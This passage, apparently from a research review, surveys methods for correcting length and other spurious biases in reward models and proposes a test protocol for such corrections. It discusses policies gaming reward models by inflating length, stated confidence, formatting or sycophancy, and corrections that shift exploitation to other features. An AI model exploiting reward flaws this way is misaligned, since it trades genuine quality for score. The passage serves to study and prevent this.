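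The form of the penalty may matter too. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, found that subtracting a length penalty lowered the task reward at every strength they tried. With subtraction, a policy can raise its total reward by writing a short bad answer. They multiply the reward by a factor that falls with length instead:

$$\hat r = r \cdot \frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

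where ℓ is the response's length and ℓ̄ is the average length in its group. With α = 1, a perfect answer of average length earns 0.5 and one half as long earns 0.67, but a worthless answer earns nothing at any length. On a set of mathematics problems, this policy reached 88.7% accuracy with 2,405 tokens per answer, compared with 87.2% and 5,788 tokens for ordinary reinforcement learning. A policy trained with one of the subtractive penalties reached only 60.5%, although it also used half as many tokens.

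The formula requires rewards between 0 and 1. Many reward models give negative scores, and multiplying a negative score by a factor that shrinks with length would reward longer responses. Nobody seems to have tested whether multiplication also prevents a rise in stated confidence.

### Two published corrections tested again

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two of the corrections from the previous section, Huang and colleagues' calibration and the probe from *One Bias After Another*. They applied each to five reward models, four of which they class as state of the art, and selected responses with best-of-n.

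On AlpacaEval, the calibration cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length, pooled across all prompts, from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n selection compares responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, all four state-of-the-art models ended with a negative correlation, which in three of them was stronger than the correlation before calibration. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all five models ended with a positive correlation within prompts, and in the same four it was stronger than before.

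A curve fitted across prompts can easily have this effect. Suppose answers to prompts that call for 300 words score 2 points higher on average than answers to prompts that call for 100 words, while length makes no difference among answers to the same prompt. The fitted curve rises by 0.01 points per word, so after the developer subtracts it, a 150-word answer scores 0.5 points less than an equally good 100-word answer to the same prompt. If long answers mostly come from hard problems, where scores are low, the curve slopes down instead, and subtracting it gives longer answers a bonus. This could explain the result on GSM8K.

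The calibration did not consistently improve the selected responses. Compared with the uncorrected reward, it lowered the length-controlled win rate for two reward models and raised it for two others, and it lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 3.6 points for one. Two of these three declines exceeded the margin of error. In earlier DPO experiments by Huang and colleagues, the calibration raised the win rate in all four combinations of policy and reward model. Those experiments used different reward models, so the results are compatible, but a developer can't assume that the calibration will help with a new reward model.

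The probe did better, improving the quality of the selected responses for four of the five reward models. Lamparth, Fein and Kochenderfer, who co-wrote the paper, had helped to develop the probe, so this part of the re-test is not independent.

Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published methods for reducing bias in preference learning. Five of them, including the calibration and the probe from the re-tests, lowered true quality in at least one reported setting. Another 12 improved the quality of a policy's responses, but their developers did not report the effect on a stated list of other spurious features. The developers of the remaining 13 did not measure the quality of a policy's responses. None of the developers measured the policy's stated confidence.

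The survey therefore found no method with enough evidence to certify success. The standard is demanding, and a method may work without meeting it. The twelve methods that produced better policies may have had no side effects, or side effects too small to matter.

### Updating the correction during training

A correction estimated before training may become inaccurate as the policy's responses change. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), MiniMax's technical report on its reasoning model, describes this problem with reward models that are themselves language models. Checking these models and correcting their length bias before training often failed to prevent the bias during reinforcement learning. The developers now monitor whether responses grow longer without better results, and recalibrate the reward model when they do. The report gives no figures for how well this works.

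*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) measures how closely a policy follows any dependence on length that remains in its reward. The reward comes from a critic, a network that reinforcement learning normally uses to predict how well a response will do. The critic's scores favoured short responses. With four strengths of correction, from none to full, training changed response length by −35%, −4%, +13% and +34%. The full correction replaced a drift towards short responses with an almost equally large drift towards long ones. A strength between the two middle settings would probably have kept length steady, but the researchers could only learn this by training policies.

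Retraining the reward model during policy training can avoid the drift towards longer responses without any correction for length. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), the reward comes from a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish human responses from the policy's. When the researchers froze the discriminator before training the policy, average response length grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. When they kept retraining it on the policy's latest responses, length grew only from 553 to 648 tokens and stayed much closer to that of human responses. The discriminator could still use length as a feature, but once the policy wrote too much, excessive length became a sign of machine-written text and lowered the reward.

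Neither study used a reward model trained on preference pairs. Researchers can label new data for a discriminator without annotators, since they know which responses the policy wrote, but a preference model needs new judgements from annotators. A correction fitted to scores and lengths needs no labels, so developers could easily refit it on the policy's latest responses.

### Whether better data avoids substitution

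No study seems to have tested whether matching, ties or reweighting leads to substitution. Researchers have trained policies on length-balanced data, and some of those policies got worse. As Lamparth and colleagues note, the results look like overcorrection, but harmful substitution would look the same because nobody measured another spurious feature. The published tests of random-winner ties and of patterning covered only the reward model or used a simple choice task. Patterning had one side effect that a benchmark could detect, the loss of accuracy on harmless prompts that look alarming.

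The proof that audits are insufficient covers corrections applied to a reward's scores. It doesn't formally cover changes to the training data, although Lamparth and colleagues expect the conclusion to hold for those too. Their method of comparing two policies applies to both kinds of correction, because it doesn't depend on how the developer produced the corrected reward.

Changing the data can also cause substitution inside the reward model, before any policy is involved. The linear model from the earlier sections shows how. Suppose annotators reward length with a weight of 0.3 and don't care about formatting, but differences in length and formatting have a correlation of 0.5. The developer adds three ties for every ordinary pair:

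| Training data | Length weight | Formatting weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 0.30 | 0 |
| Ordinary pairs and ties that differ only in length | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Ordinary pairs and ties that differ independently in length and formatting | 0.07 | 0.03 |

When ties differ only in length, the reward model uses formatting to predict the labels instead, because the chosen responses still tend to be longer and longer responses tend to be more formatted. With β = 0.1, a formatting weight of 0.12 multiplies the odds of a response with one more unit of formatting by 3.3. Ties that vary several features at once largely prevent this shift to formatting. Subtracting the length term from the finished model's scores would have left the formatting weight at zero, so a correction after training can be safer in this respect than a narrow change to the data.

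A related experiment shows why changes in scale need checking here too. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the usual labels with softer ones, such as an 80% chance that the chosen response is better. With the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, one version of the soft labels made the reward model react less to edits of length, sentiment and agreement. It also shrank the margins on ordinary pairs by 17%, while accuracy changed by only 0.1 points, so part of the smaller reaction may come from smaller scores overall. To separate this scale effect from a real drop in sensitivity, Lin and colleagues compared each model with a copy of the uncorrected model, with its scores scaled down to match. Their main comparisons use fixed pairs and edited responses, so they don't show what a policy would do.

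No one seems to have published an independent replication of the substitution experiment. The closest follow-up is *From Constitutions to Control* by Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), who include Lamparth. They built a reward from 89 separately scored behaviours, based on the document in which Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave. They then changed the weights of individual behaviours, selected the highest-scoring response to each prompt from a fixed pool, and trained three models of 12 to 20 billion parameters to imitate those responses.

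The changes mostly affected only the behaviour they targeted. Shifting the weights on political argument changed the models' political lean but had little effect on how harmful their responses were. A penalty on sycophancy made the models' ratings of a text depend less on whether the user liked it. However, a higher weight on helpfulness also made some models' answers more liberal.

This is encouraging evidence that substitution can be avoided when a reward represents many behaviours separately. But selecting from a fixed pool gives a policy fewer chances to find new ways to gain reward than reinforcement learning does. Gaebler and colleagues also warn that optimisation pressure could shift to any behaviour missing from their list.

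### A test protocol

The recommendations in *Reward Bias Substitution*, together with the later results, suggest the following procedure for a developer who wants to claim that a correction works:

1. Before training, list the features that the policy should not exploit. Lamparth and colleagues recommend at least length, stated confidence and sycophancy, and formatting is an obvious addition.
2. Optimise the same starting model against the original and the corrected reward, using best-of-n or a short run of reinforcement learning with the same settings. Repeat this with a starting model from a different family.
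3. Compare the two policies' responses on every listed feature, and report the direction of each change.
4. Measure quality in a way that does not share the reward model's preferences, for example with questions that have known answers or with people who check the facts.
5. Calculate correlations between score and length within prompts as well as across them.
6. Report the standard deviation of the scores before and after the correction. If it changed, rescale the corrected scores and repeat the comparison.
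7. If quality did not improve, try fractions of the correction.
8. Estimate the correction again from a different audit set, such as one labelled by people instead of a language model, and check that the outcome is the same.

If the remedy changes the data, the developer trains one reward model on the original pairs and another on the changed pairs, then follows the same steps. In step 7, the number of added ties or the degree of balancing replaces the fraction.

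The comparison also needs enough responses, because a small study can miss a side effect. Suppose stated confidence varies between responses with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the correction raises its average by 0.04, as in the reinforcement learning experiment. With 50 independent responses from each policy, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 0.08, so the change would look like noise, but with 1,000 from each the margin is under 0.02 and the change would be clear.
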